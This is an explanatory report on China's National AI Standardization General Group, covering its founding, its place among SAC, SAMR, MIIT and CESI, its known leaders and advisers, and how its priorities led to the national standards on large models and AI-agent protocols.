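# China's National AI Standardization General Group: governance, membership and expert advisers

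## What the General Group is and who it answers to

The National AI Standardization General Group (国家人工智能标准化总体组) plans and coordinates China's technical standards for artificial intelligence. The Standardization Administration of China created it in January 2018, along with an Expert Advisory Group of scholars and specialists who advise the General Group on its plans. Some English texts translate the General Group's name as "Overall Group" or "General Working Group".

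A technical standard sets terms, interfaces, test methods or requirements that makers and buyers of a product agree to use. An AI standard might define machine learning, describe how to measure how fast a server trains a model, or set a rule for labelling AI-generated images. Many Chinese bodies write AI standards, and the General Group's job is to coordinate their work. On the available evidence, it neither writes nor approves standards.

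### The kinds of Chinese standard

China classifies its standards first by who issues them. The state issues national standards, which cover the whole country. Ministries issue sector standards (also called industry standards) for their own industries. Trade and professional associations issue association standards, which anyone may adopt. Local governments and individual companies also issue standards.

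National standards also differ in force. Companies must comply with mandatory standards, and the state encourages them to use recommended ones. Guidance documents are weaker still, and suit technologies that are changing too fast for a full standard.

| Kind | Code | Who issues it | An example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| National, mandatory | GB | The State Council, or an agency it authorises | GB 45438-2025, labelling of AI-generated content |
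| National, recommended | GB/T | SAC | GB/T 5271.31-2006, vocabulary of machine learning |
| National, guidance document | GB/Z | SAC | Grading of AI terminals, part 1 (2026) |
| Sector | Varies by industry; SJ for electronics | The ministry in charge | Project 2023-0035T-SJ, AI visual inspection in the electronics industry |
| Association | T/ and the association's code | The association | T/CESA 1230-2022, industrial AI visual inspection systems |

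A standard in preparation has a project number, which usually indicates its type. *China AI Laws and Regulations, policies and Standards 2023* (Xu, 2023) lists national projects with numbers ending in "T-469" and electronics-sector projects with numbers ending in "T-SJ".

The term "recommended" can mislead foreign readers. DigiChina's *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* (2018) compares standards that serve domestic policy to regulation, because they set out requirements against which a company can be audited, even where they do not formally bind it. For example, China's 2023 rules require providers of certain generative AI services to file a record with the authorities. Xu describes a technical document on basic security requirements, then close to release, that was meant to support this filing. Although the document was not a mandatory standard, providers that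 wanted to file had strong reason to follow it.

### SAC, SAMR and MIIT

In January 2018 SAC belonged to the General Administration of Quality Supervision, Inspection and Quarantine. That March, the National People's Congress approved a government reorganization that merged the Administration with other regulators into a new agency, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR, 国家市场监督管理总局). SAMR took over SAC's duties and kept the SAC name for standards work. A translator's note to CESI's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper* (2018) therefore describes SAC as a component of SAMR, which ranks as a ministry under the State Council, China's cabinet.

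Official documents now carry the names of both SAMR and SAC. SAMR (国家市场监督管理总局) approved sixteen guidance documents on 30 April 2026 in *关于批准发布《人工智能终端智能化分级 第1部分：参考框架》等16项国家标准化指导性技术文件的公告* (2026). The notice gives SAC's name in brackets after SAMR's in the text, and both names at the end.

The merger explains why accounts differ on who founded the General Group. In August 2020 Guo Huanxin, a deputy director in SAMR's department for the technical management of standards, said that SAMR had approved the General Group and the Expert Advisory Group, according to 环球网's *全国信标委人工智能分委会成立大会暨第一次全体会议在京召开* (2020), a Chinese news report. SAMR did not exist in January 2018, so Guo was presumably crediting it with an act of the agency it had absorbed. Texts naming SAMR as founder therefore do not conflict with those naming SAC.

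The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) issues sector standards in its own field. It has had an AI committee for these standards since December 2024, as TechNode's *China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology establishes AI Standardization Technical Committee* (2024) reported. MIIT also supervises the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), the research institute that houses the General Group's secretariat. The General Group's staff therefore come under MIIT, although on paper the group answers to SAC, and through SAC to SAMR, a separate ministry-level agency. It is harder to establish how much say MIIT has over the group through CESI.

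### The founding in January 2018

China had no standards body dedicated to AI when SAC acted. CESI reviewed the AI-related work of five national technical committees, which are standing bodies that each draft and review standards in one field. The five covered information technology, automation (which includes robots), audio and video, information security, and intelligent transport. According to the white paper, such scattered efforts could not support the field as a whole. Several committees worked on neighbouring subjects with unclear boundaries, so two could easily write competing standards for the same thing.

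The evidence for the exact founding date is thin. *National Artificial Intelligence Standardization Overall Group established to promote AI standardization process* gives 18 January 2018, but it is a machine-translated press report, apparently from the newspaper *21st Century Business Herald*, that survives on a commercial blog. The date is still plausible because the white paper CESI put on its website on 24 January refers to both groups as already approved that month. The 18th may be the date of the public launch, with SAC's approval some days earlier.

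Sources also differ on where the General Group's mandate came from. SESEC, the Seconded European Standardization Expert in China, is a project that tracks Chinese standards for European standards bodies. Its *SAC/TC28/SC42 AI Standards Week in 2025* traces the General Group to the State Council's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of 2017. The 2018 press report instead describes the founding as a response to MIIT's three-year action plan for the AI industry, published the month before.

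Both plans called for AI standards. *Excerpts from China's 'White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Standardization'* (Ding, 2018) includes a translated summary of each. The State Council wanted to gradually build a framework of standards for common foundations, interoperability, industrial applications, cybersecurity and privacy. MIIT's list was nearly the same but added systems for evaluating AI products. Neither summary includes an instruction to set up a coordinating group.

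SAC's founding notice would settle the question, but it does not appear to be public. The State Council's plan is more likely to be the formal basis, because the State Council ranked above SAC's parent agency and MIIT did not. MIIT's plan may better explain the timing. These are inferences from rank and dates, and both accounts could be right.

### The three tasks

SESEC sets out three tasks for the General Group, and they match the remit in the 2018 press report closely.

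The group drafts plans and policies for AI standards, as well as the layout of the standards system, which is a map of all the standards a field needs, including gaps and dependencies. As of January 2018, the layout had six parts: foundations, platforms and support, key technologies, products and services, applications, and safety and ethics. Terminology was at the bottom because everything else relies on it. Industry-specific standards were at the top, and safety and ethics spanned all the layers.

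The Standardization Administration of China (SAC) then set out an official layout in its *Guidelines for the Construction of a National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Standards* (2020), which it issued jointly with MIIT and other central bodies. The General Group is responsible for drafting documents of this kind, but the agencies issued this one in their own names, and the public record does not show what part the group played in it. In his August 2020 speech, Guo listed the group's creation and the release of the guidelines as separate achievements.

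The General Group is also tasked with assigning technical content to the relevant committees, whose work can overlap in areas such as computing hardware. In CESI's *National AI Standardization Work Report* (2025), the committee on semiconductor equipment and materials (TC203) handles chip materials, the committee on integrated circuits (TC599) handles chip performance requirements and evaluation, and the information technology committee (TC28) handles the links between accelerator cards and the clusters that combine different chips. Both TC599 and TC28 could claim a proposed standard for testing how well a thousand chips work together, since it concerns both chip performance and clusters, but on CESI's division it would probably go to TC28. CESI's president presented the report on the General Group's behalf, so it is good evidence of how the group sees the division of labour, but weaker evidence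 that the group itself decided each allocation.

The last of the three tasks is to link basic standards to industry application standards. SESEC calls this a "conversion mechanism", while the press report calls it a "transmission mechanism", which is closer to the Chinese (传导机制). Terms and methods defined once in general standards are meant to carry over into the standards of particular industries. In machine vision, for example, the sector projects that Xu lists for 2023 include a general specification for industrial systems that inspect the appearance of products, as well as specifications for on-line inspection in the power industry and in electronics. If the industry specifications reuse the definitions and tests of the general one, a supplier can adapt one product for each industry instead of starting again every time.

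CESI reports that TC28 develops "AI+" standards with the committees for coal, finance, steel, medical devices, and oil and gas. No public document seems to explain how the General Group steers this cooperation, or whether an industry committee must accept a basic standard it objects to.

Besides these three tasks, Xu lists pilot trials, promotion of standards and engagement in international standardization. CESI's later white paper, translated by CSET as *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper (2021 edition)* (2021), recommends relying on the General Group and the national AI subcommittee to organise Chinese institutions and companies for this international work.

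### How it differs from a technical committee

Readers most easily confuse the General Group with the national AI subcommittee (SAC/TC28/SC42), which is the AI branch of the information technology committee and mirrors the international subcommittee ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. The two Chinese bodies differ in standing, but CESI provides the secretariat for both, and in July 2025 they held their plenary meetings one after the other at the same event in Beijing.

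The Standardization Law, in the version in force since 1 January 2018, provides for technical committees but not for general groups. Under the law, an authority that makes recommended standards must organise a technical committee of interested parties to draft and review them. For mandatory standards, it may entrust a committee with the same work.

The paperwork differs accordingly. *第一届全国机械储能标准化技术委员会（SAC/TC622）组成方案* is the founding plan of a typical national committee, the one on mechanical energy storage. It gives the committee's number, scope, matching ISO committee, secretariat and 52 members with their employers, and names the bodies responsible for daily management and professional guidance. The AI subcommittee went through similar steps. At its first meeting in August 2020, 环球网 reported, an official read out the document approving it, and the members considered a charter. At the time,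 it had 48 expert members and 173 member organisations.

No charter or working rules for the General Group appear to be public. More is public about a similar structure for intelligent manufacturing, which has existed since 2016. SESEC (2020) describes a notice in which SAMR and MIIT renewed that structure, with new lists of members. Its general group works under a coordination group led by the administrator of SAC and a deputy minister of MIIT. The general group's duties closely resemble those of its AI counterpart: it develops plans and policies, coordinates the technical content of national standards, runs pilots and organises international work. SAC may well have modelled the AI group on it. But the known accounts of the AI group's founding mention only a general group and an advisory group. They mention no coordination group of senior officials above the two, so there is no published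 line of command between the General Group and the ministries.

It is fairly clear that the AI subcommittee drafts standards and the General Group does not. According to SESEC (2026), the subcommittee develops standards ranging from basic and technical ones to risk management, governance, products and applications, while the General Group's remit covers plans, allocation and links. Xu likewise lists the subcommittee among three major standards-developing organisations for AI and describes the General Group separately. SESEC blurred this distinction in 2025 when it wrote that the General Group would "prioritize the standards development" in five areas, including tests of computing power and protocols for AI agents. This is best read as choosing what the committees should work on, since nothing in the group's known remit gives it a drafting procedure of its own.

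Neither the General Group nor a technical committee can approve a national standard. A technical committee can draft a recommended standard and pass it at technical review, but SAC must then approve and publish it. The General Group takes no part in those steps. Its influence comes earlier, in deciding which standards China needs and which committee should write them, though it is unclear whether its view would bind a committee that disagreed. SAC created the group and also oversees the national committees, so it would be the natural body to settle such a disagreement.

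## How to establish who sits on the General Group and who advises it

No full list of the General Group's members appears to be public. Its leaders are easier to identify because reporters and meeting organisers sometimes mention them by title. Very little is published about ordinary members, so researchers may be tempted to rely on lists that belong to other bodies.

### The leaders of 2018

Zhao Bo, then head of CESI, was the General Group's first leader, according to *National Artificial Intelligence Standardization Overall Group established to promote AI standardization process*, the machine-translated press report that also gives the founding date. The report lists six institutions as the source of the deputy leaders: Alibaba Cloud, "HKUST", the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Peking University, Beihang University and an "Institute of Instrumental Technology and Economy". The last is almost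 certainly the Instrumentation Technology and Economy Institute, which contributed to CESI's 2021 white paper. The translation uses the phrase "deputy head candidate", so it is not quite certain that all six received a post.

"HKUST" here probably means iFlytek, a company best known for speech recognition, rather than the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. iFlytek's Chinese name is 科大讯飞, and 科大 is a common short form for a university of science and technology. Later in the article, a vice president of "HKUST" describes what standards he wants "as an enterprise in the artificial intelligence industry", an odd way to describe a university. The Chinese original would show which is meant, but neither it nor an official notice of the appointments appears to be online.

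The article names only one deputy, Wu Wenjun, a professor at Beihang. Almost six years later, SESEC's *Report on the Plenary Meeting of SAC/TC28/SC42 Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists Wu Wenjun, deputy leader of the General Group, among those who attended the AI subcommittee's meeting in Xi'an on 22 December 2023. SESEC does not give his employer, but the name and title match closely enough to treat him as the same person. The match also makes the 2018 article more credible, since SESEC had its own observers' account of the meeting to draw on. It is unknown whether the other deputies are still in place.

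### Who leads the group now

No public document seems to name the General Group's current leader. The best guess is Liu Xiangang, the president of CESI, assuming that whoever holds that job also leads the group.

Yang Xudong was apparently the CESI president who presented the General Group's work report in July 2025, although the title slide of CESI's presentation does not give the speaker's name. SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025) does not confirm this, because it covers the subcommittee's own session, which was opened by Fan Kefeng, a CESI vice president.

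Liu had become president by October 2026. He presented a report on standards for new industries at a forum on 13 October, according to Xinhua's *工业和信息化部将以标准引领新产业创新生态建设* (2026). MIIT gave him the same title in its notice of a trade union congress at CESI on 30 October.

Yang seems to have moved from CESI to MIIT. SESEC's *Composition Plan of the 5th National Technical Committee on Information Technology Standardization* is a roster of TC28, the parent committee of the AI subcommittee. It lists a Yang Xudong of MIIT's Department of Electronic Information as a vice chairman and Liu Xiangang of CESI as secretary-general. SESEC posted the roster in June 2026. The document is undated but probably later than July 2025, when Fan was still secretary-general. The name is the basis for inferring that the two Yang Xudongs are the same man, but the move would not be surprising, since MIIT supervises CESI.

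The case for Liu therefore rests on two earlier CESI presidents. Zhao led the General Group in 2018, and Yang (if it was Yang) presented its report in 2025. CESI also houses the secretariat, which makes its president a natural choice. But two cases are few, and presenting a report is weaker evidence than holding the top post. Yang could have kept the leadership when he changed jobs, or SAC could have appointed somebody else.

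Recent official events have not cleared this up. Fan spoke at SAMR's press conference on AI standards on 24 November 2026, alongside Sun Wei, a deputy director of SAMR's standards innovation department. *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准* (付, 2026) gives Fan only his CESI title and does not mention the General Group. A reader who needs a firm answer would have to ask the secretariat at CESI or find a meeting programme that gives the leader's full title.

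### The Expert Advisory Group

Pan Yunhe, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, chaired the Expert Advisory Group when SAC set it up. The 2018 press report describes the other advisers only as well-known AI experts and scholars from around the country. No fuller list appears to be public, and it is unclear whether Pan still chairs the group or how often it meets.

The advisers advise the General Group on its plans for AI standards, the standards system and policy measures. The General Group itself drafts roughly the same material, so the advisers presumably comment on which standards China should have and in what order. Nothing suggests that they review the text of individual standards.

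The General Group probably does not have to follow its expert advisers' advice. As their role is described, they have a duty to advise but no power to approve or block a plan. Without a charter, this is not certain. An unpublished rule could, for example, require the General Group to consult them before it sends a plan to SAC. No public record exists of any specific advice, so their influence in practice is also hard to judge.

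Two other panels have similar names and are better documented. CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee* covers a committee that advises the government on science and technology plans involving AI. The Ministry of Science and Technology announced it on 15 November 2017, two months before SAC acted. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts 27 members, most of them academics and researchers, with five from industry. CSET has also profiled an AI expert group under the Ministry of Education. A scholar could easily sit on more than one of these panels, but a seat on either of these two is not evidence of a seat on the Expert Advisory Group.

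### Ministries

The public record shows what ministries do in connection with the General Group, but not whether any ministry is a member or whether officials attend as guests.

Five central bodies issued the 2020 guidelines on the AI standards system: the Standardization Administration of China, MIIT, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Science and Technology. They did not need seats on the General Group to do so.

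The TC28 roster shows formal participation in another body. It lists each official's position, so there is no doubt about who is a member. The chairman is Xiong Jijun, whom Xinhua identifies as a vice minister of MIIT. Three of the five vice chairmen come from MIIT departments, and the other two come from the Equipment Development Department of the Central Military Commission and the State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defence. SAMR has an ordinary member, as do centres attached to the health, education and human resources authorities.

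Ministries also work directly with the AI subcommittee. SESEC reported that by December 2023 the subcommittee had helped MIIT prepare a plan for standards in new industries and had finished draft ethical guidelines on AI research for the Ministry of Science and Technology. It was also setting up a medical working group that the National Health Commission would lead. Ministries therefore have several ways to pursue their interests in AI standards without going through the General Group.

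If SAC built the General Group along the same lines as TC28, MIIT and SAMR would be the ministries most likely to have people on it. There is no direct evidence for this.

### Lists that readers mistake for the membership

Four lists of organisations or people are easy to take for the General Group's membership, and well-known companies appear on all of them.

The oldest list that can be mistaken for the General Group's membership names the 30 organisations that contributed to CESI's white paper of January 2018. The General Group was founded that same month, and commentators often discuss it together with the white paper. The 2021 edition is even easier to misread, because its title page names the General Group as a "guidance unit" and CESI as the "compiling unit", and CSET's translation then lists more than fifty contributing institutions. An organisation listed in either edition helped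 to write that document, which does not show that it belonged to the General Group.

The AI subcommittee has a much larger membership than the General Group. According to SESEC, in July 2025 it had 62 expert members and 602 enterprise members in 27 working groups, and it was adding 58 enterprise members a year. It also has separate leadership. At the Xi'an meeting, Lin Ning was the subcommittee's chairperson and Wu Fei was her deputy, while Wu Wenjun attended for the General Group.

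Even specialist outlets confuse the names. The business news site EqualOcean called the subcommittee "the national standardization AI group" when it reported on the first meeting in August 2020, and placed it under a committee for educational technology. SESEC's *Brief introduction to the Product and Service Working Group* places it under the information security committee, although it gives the right code, TC28/SC42. The code is therefore a more reliable way to identify the subcommittee than its English name, but the General Group does not appear to have a code.

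MIIT/TC1, the ministry's own committee, has 41 members. MIIT's founding plan, *工业和信息化部人工智能标准化技术委员会筹建方案*, called for a chair of recognised authority, vice chairs from research institutes, and members from companies, research institutes, universities, associations and third-party bodies. It placed the secretariat at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, not at CESI, which is a vice-chair organisation. CESI's presence on both MIIT/TC1 and the General Group makes them look more closely connected than the documents establish.

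Finally, the TC28 roster lists 114 names. TC28 covers information technology in general, so many of its members have no particular connection with AI. They include makers of printers, databases and office software, as well as several military units.

Some people are on more than one list. You Fang of Huawei, for example, is on the TC28 roster, and TechNode also reported him as a member of MIIT/TC1. So a biography that says someone "sits on the national AI standards committee" could refer to any of several bodies. The Chinese name usually identifies which one. The General Group is a 总体组, the subcommittee is a 分委会 or 分技术委员会, and MIIT/TC1's name begins with the ministry's, 工业和信息化部.

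### Six companies, one at a time

The evidence of a place on the General Group is strongest for Alibaba, whose cloud company supplied a deputy leader in 2018. The press report does not name the person, and there is no later confirmation. Alibaba Cloud also has a member on TC28, and Judy Zhu Hongru, who works on standards at the cloud unit, is on MIIT/TC1.

iFlytek probably also supplied a deputy leader, if "HKUST" is a mistranslation of its name. Nothing else connects it with the General Group. It has a seat on TC28 and has worked with CESI on a draft national standard for grading the intelligence of robots and other embodied AI systems.

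Huawei has no documented seat on the General Group. The press report quotes Song Zhe, a Huawei vice president, who wanted open source to play an important part in AI standard-setting, but does not identify him as holding a post in the group. He may only have attended the launch. Huawei is very active in neighbouring bodies, and it helped write a performance test for AI servers, along with Inspur, Sugon and the American chipmaker Nvidia.

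Baidu does not appear in any known account of the General Group. Baidu manager Ma Yanjun is a member of MIIT/TC1, and Chen Shangyi represents the company on TC28.

Tencent is in the same position. Its employee Dai Wei was a deputy leader of the AI subcommittee's product and service working group. Shortening this to "deputy group leader" in a summary could easily create a false link with the General Group.

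**SenseTime**, a computer vision company, has the least documented involvement of the six. It contributed to both white papers and has a member, Lin Dahua, on TC28. Whether SenseTime or iFlytek is a member of MIIT/TC1 has not been established.

| Company | General Group | 2018 white paper | AI subcommittee | MIIT/TC1 | TC28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Deputy leader from Alibaba Cloud, 2018 | Yes | Not established | Yes | Yes, through Alibaba Cloud |
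| iFlytek | Probable deputy leader, 2018 | Yes | Worked on a draft; membership not established | Not established | Yes |
| Huawei | Not established | Yes | Worked on drafts; membership not established | Yes | Yes |
| Baidu | Not established | Yes | Worked on a draft; membership not established | Yes | Yes |
| Tencent | Not established | Yes | Working group deputy leader | Yes | Yes |
| SenseTime | Not established | Yes | Not established | Not established | Yes |

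"Not established" means there is no good evidence either way. The subcommittee has 602 enterprise members, so it may well include all six companies. It is harder to tell whether the General Group does, because even its size is unknown.

### Who is missing

In June 2018 Jeffrey Ding, Paul Triolo and Samm Sacks, writing for DigiChina, criticised the first white paper for drawing most of its drafters from the private sector and including no major civil society groups. Such groups led similar discussions in the United States, and the three gave as examples the Partnership on AI, the AI Now Institute and the research community concerned with fairness and accountability in machine learning. They also worried that if China succeeded in shaping international AI standards, government-driven technical organisations could gain influence at the expense of independent voices.

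The 30 organisations listed as contributors are 21 companies, five universities, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a software centre in Shanghai and CESI itself. Three of the companies are the Chinese arms of IBM, Intel and Panasonic.

So the drafting was open to academics and at least some foreign businesses. This partly answers the claim that Chinese technology companies wrote the paper alone, but not the criticism that civil society groups were absent. A university laboratory may study bias or privacy without representing the people whose data a company collects. The paper still addresses civil society groups' concerns, and Ding, Triolo and Sacks themselves called its discussion of data privacy "thoughtful and at times frank".

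The three authors were writing about the drafters of a document, so their criticism can't be applied directly to the General Group, but what is known of the group's leadership fits the same pattern. In 2018 its leader and deputies came from CESI, one or two companies, two universities and two research bodies. None came from a civil society organisation or a foreign company. The roster of TC28, a neighbouring committee, has no consumer or advocacy group either, although it includes AMD and Microsoft. Neither list covers the General Group's ordinary members, who could be more or less varied.

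## How a priority becomes a work plan and then a standard

A national AI standard usually starts as a heading in a government framework and ends with a notice from SAMR and SAC.

| Step | Who acts | Who can stop it | General Group's documented role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | MIIT, SAC and other central bodies | Probably any agency that has to sign | A remit to draft such plans, but no visible part in either framework |
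| Priorities | The General Group and the AI subcommittee | Not established | Announced five in July 2025 |
| Study | A task force or a committee's working group | Presumably the body that set it up | Named the leaders of a task force in 2023 |
| Project | A technical committee proposes it and SAC approves it | SAC | A remit to coordinate which committee takes a subject, but no known veto |
| Draft and comment | A committee's working group | The committee, at technical review | None found |
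| Publication | SAMR and SAC | SAMR and SAC | None found |

For a sector standard, the ministry in charge approves the project and publishes the result.

### The frameworks of 2020 and 2024

The 2020 guidelines list the Standardization Administration of China (SAC) first among their five issuers and MIIT last. MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024) lists the ministry itself first, followed by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the National Development and Reform Commission (the planning commission) and SAC, and does not list the science ministry.

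The agency named first probably led the work. Rank cannot explain why SAC came first in 2020, because it is only part of a ministry-level agency. The drafting history of the 2024 guidelines also suggests that MIIT led them. According to CSET, MIIT's Science and Technology Department released a draft that January and allowed two weeks for comments. SAC's drop to last place may mean little in itself, since the agencies after the lead seem to be listed in the usual order of rank.

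The 2024 guidelines focus more on industry. They add a part on "new-style industrialization", which covers AI in manufacturing from product design to marketing. They also add headings for large models, agents and embodied AI (AI that controls robots and other physical machines), and drop the separate headings for courts, public security and gaming. The part on manufacturing looks more like MIIT's influence than the heading for large models does, since any lead agency would probably have added large models by 2024.

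The 2020 guidelines called for preparatory research on more than 20 key standards by 2021 and an initial standards system by 2023. The 2024 guidelines set three targets for 2026: more than 50 new national and sector standards, over 1,000 companies promoting and applying standards, and Chinese participation in at least 20 international standards.

It is less clear whether any formal power moved. SAC still approves national standards, and MIIT may have led in 2024 simply because the document concerns the AI industry. The change still matters for the General Group because the ministry that supervises CESI now leads work on the framework the group works from, although the group answers to SAC.

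No newer edition of the 2024 guidelines appears to be public. CSET's translators had not seen one by October 2025, and SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) still describes the 2024 edition as the AI subcommittee's main guiding document. The guidelines' targets run only to 2026, so a successor would be due soon.

The next step is to turn the framework into a list of standards to write. After the 2020 guidelines, CESI did this in the 2021 edition of its white paper, which CSET has translated and which includes a detailed list of AI standards. The white paper credits the General Group as a "guidance unit". This is the closest public link between the group and the work of turning a framework into detailed plans, though "guidance" could mean anything from close editing to lending a name.

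### The plenary of 8 July 2025

Companies and technical committees could request standards before the General Group met. CESI reports that a call for suggestions had identified 187 needs for standards by 3 January 2025. On 24 February, 20 organisations from fields including chips, large models, steel and power attended a closed-door seminar on what standards they needed. On 5 March, 12 technical committees and 13 large state-owned enterprises held a similar discussion.

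The General Group's plenary on 8 July opened the AI Standards Week in Beijing, which drew more than 600 people. CESI's president presented the work report on the group's behalf. SESEC lists five priorities:

- benchmarks for computing power, to compare AI hardware
- evaluation of large models
- guidelines to help organisations select and apply large models
- embodied intelligence
- protocols for AI agents, so that agents from different suppliers can work together.

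The work report also treats AI safety and governance as a key area. SESEC's list of five leaves out safety, perhaps because SESEC describes them as "technical areas". The omission is therefore weak evidence that the group gave safety a lower priority.

At least some of the work on the list had already started. The work report describes the project for guidelines on selecting large models (20252038-Z-469) as approved, and it also gives numbers for four projects on embodied intelligence.

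SESEC's account of the plenary mentions no vote, consensus procedure or objection. Some projects were already well advanced, so members most likely endorsed a list that CESI had prepared. They may still have argued over it beforehand, or held a vote that no outside observer reported.

The General Group's priorities are also hard to separate from the AI subcommittee's. SESEC's December 2025 report attributes the same five priorities to the subcommittee, and it credits the two bodies jointly with identifying 280 standards for the national AI framework by July 2025.

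There appears to be no record of a later plenary of the General Group. The subcommittee held a second Standards Week from 24 to 26 December 2025, where an MIIT official and two CESI managers gave the main speeches. SESEC's *SAC/SC42(Artificial Intelligence) Second Standards Week in December 2025* does not mention a session of the General Group. SESEC's *Summary of China’s SAC/TC28 Standards Week of 2026* (2026) does not mention one either, although the head of SAC and a vice minister of MIIT spoke at the TC28 event.

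In December the subcommittee added two priorities to the original five, one on grading the intelligence of consumer devices and one on a model for assessing how well companies use AI. If the General Group approved the additions, it did not do so publicly.

### From study to publication

The General Group can set up task groups to study a subject. CESI's work report includes plans for more research on "hot topics" through technical task groups under the General Group. A task group can recommend standards, but a technical committee still has to take up the work.

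A national project then needs SAC's approval, but work can begin before it is approved and given a number. In June 2026, SESEC found experts discussing two agent projects that were still waiting for approval, one on managing agents' skills and one on agents that operate graphical interfaces. Project numbers contain a Z for guidance documents and a T for recommended standards.

The General Group's influence over which committee handles a subject should matter most at this stage, but no public document shows that the group has rejected a proposal or that SAC has asked for its consent. The subcommittee also runs its own calls for projects, including a new round planned for 2026.

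Disagreements become much more visible once there is a draft. At the July 2025 meetings, SESEC observed "many controversies" in the working group on intelligent computing over the names of standards and whether to include certain specifications. Participants in a seminar on industrial AI models asked for changes to the names, definitions, scope and structure of three drafts. All three were guidance documents, which take much less time than full standards. The drafters planned to finish within nine months, which left time for public comments before publication in early 2026.

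Working groups also debate timing. In December 2025, experts from Alibaba Cloud presented a proposed national standard on the risks of generative AI. It was based on the framework of an international document they were also helping to write. SESEC reports that many Chinese experts wanted to publish the national version before the international one, to gain a first-mover advantage. The Alibaba experts expected to change the technical content substantially for use in China.

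SAMR and SAC make the final decision, which can itself take months. The guidance documents on grading AI devices were at the final approval stage in late December 2025, but the first part was approved only on 30 April 2026, in the Standardization Administration of China's *中华人民共和国国家标准公告 2026年第19号* (2026).

### Large models: May 2023 to February 2025

The large-model task force is the best-documented case of the General Group organising work itself. China began work on standards for testing large language models in May 2023 and announced plans for a dedicated group. On 7 July, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, the General Group named the task force's leaders, including Baidu, Huawei and Alibaba (Liao 2023, *Baidu, Huawei, and Alibaba to Spearhead China’s Effort to Draw Up LLM*).

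Participants had to show expertise in the theory and industrial use of large models and know the relevant laws and standards. Leaders also had to suggest research topics, so the companies that built the models helped decide what to study about testing them.

Three national standards on general-purpose large models followed:

| Standard | Subject |
|---|---|
| GB/T 45288.1-2025 | General requirements |
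| GB/T 45288.2-2025 | Metrics and methods for testing |
| GB/T 45288.3-2025 | Maturity of a supplier's services |

According to its cover, the Standardization Administration of China's *人工智能 大模型 第2部分* (2025) was issued and took effect on 28 February 2025, almost 20 months after the General Group named the leaders. The standard's metrics fall into two groups, one for how well a model understands material and one for how well it generates material. SESEC's December report dates all three standards to 29 December 2025, but this must be a mistake, at least for the second part. SESEC's July report had already described all three as published.

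SESEC names the subcommittee's Model and Algorithm working group as the developer of these standards, though the one on testing matches the task force's assignment. The task force may have supplied research or people to the working group, or the two may have worked mostly in parallel. SESEC also reports that the standards support China's rules on deep synthesis (AI-generated or altered media) and generative AI services, so regulators had their own reasons to want them.

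The project numbers and a full list of drafters would help test the link, but neither has been found for these three standards. SESEC reports that Siemens was the only foreign company involved in the first two parts. Comparing the drafters with the task force's members would show how much the two groups overlapped, but even a close match would not prove that the General Group caused the result.

### Agent protocols: July 2025 to June 2026

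The agent standards moved faster. An AI agent is a system that can carry out tasks with some independence, often by calling other software. In its July 2025 work report, CESI compared two foreign protocols: Anthropic's MCP, which connects an agent to tools and data, and Google's A2A, which lets agents communicate with each other. CESI called for a domestic system of agent protocols to keep the industry safe and under control.

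Later that month, CESI and more than 80 companies, universities and research bodies launched a joint initiative on agent protocols, according to Ma (2026), in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*. By December, seven guidance documents had project numbers:

| Part | Subject | Project number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | General architecture | 20254281-Z-469 |
| 2 | Identity codes | 20254969-Z-469 |
| 3 | Identity management | 20254970-Z-469 |
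| 4 | Descriptions of agents | 20254971-Z-469 |
| 5 | Discovery of agents | 20254972-Z-469 |
| 6 | Interaction between agents | 20254973-Z-469 |
| 7 | Use of tools | 20254974-Z-469 |

Pilot users, including Huawei, Tsinghua University and China Telecom, also received approval in December. In a policy on agents issued on 8 May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration, the planning commission and MIIT called for putting key standards such as the interconnection protocols into practice.

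SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* reports that SAC announced the seven documents, numbered GB/Z 185.1 to 185.7, at a press conference on 26 June 2026. Ma had reported their approval about two weeks earlier, so the press conference was a public launch. Ma counts eight documents but lists only seven subjects, and Yicai's *AI进化速递丨《人工智能 智能体互联》系列7项国家标准发布* (2026) gives the same count of seven as SAC.

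The series belongs to the AI subcommittee's programme, but available accounts don't identify which committee formally proposed it. CESI led the drafting. Ma reports more than 30 participating organisations, including Huawei, Tsinghua and Inspur. MIIT's *AI Enters the "Era of Collaboration"!* (2026) says the ministry guided CESI in organising more than 70 key enterprises. Ma's smaller figure may cover only the main drafters.

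The General Group named agent protocols as a priority, and less than a year later SAC published seven documents on them. The timing is consistent with the group's priorities steering the work, but neither Ma nor MIIT mentions the General Group, and MIIT, CESI and the companies all had reasons of their own to want these protocols.

The project numbers are another reason for caution. CESI's July report already includes project 20254289, whose number is slightly higher than that of Part 1 of the agent series. If SAC assigns numbers in order, Part 1 may have been in the plan before the General Group announced its priorities. Parts 2 to 7 have much higher numbers and probably came later.

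SAC plans to make the identity-code standards mandatory after pilot users have tested them. It has adopted this approach for fast-moving fields generally, issuing guidance first to build agreement quickly and set boundaries early. A company that waits for a mandatory standard before taking part may therefore find the main technical choices already made.

### CESI's several posts

CESI is involved in almost every step of this route. Besides acting as secretariat for the General Group and the AI subcommittee, it hosts the secretariat of the national cybersecurity committee, according to *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), a notice from the American National Standards Institute. CESI experts also serve as convenor and secretary of an international working group on AI computing methods.

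A secretariat can have a lot of influence without a formal vote, because it collects proposals, prepares papers and often decides what reaches the agenda. CESI's visible work suggests that it does much of this for the General Group, but it is unknown how much freedom the members give it.

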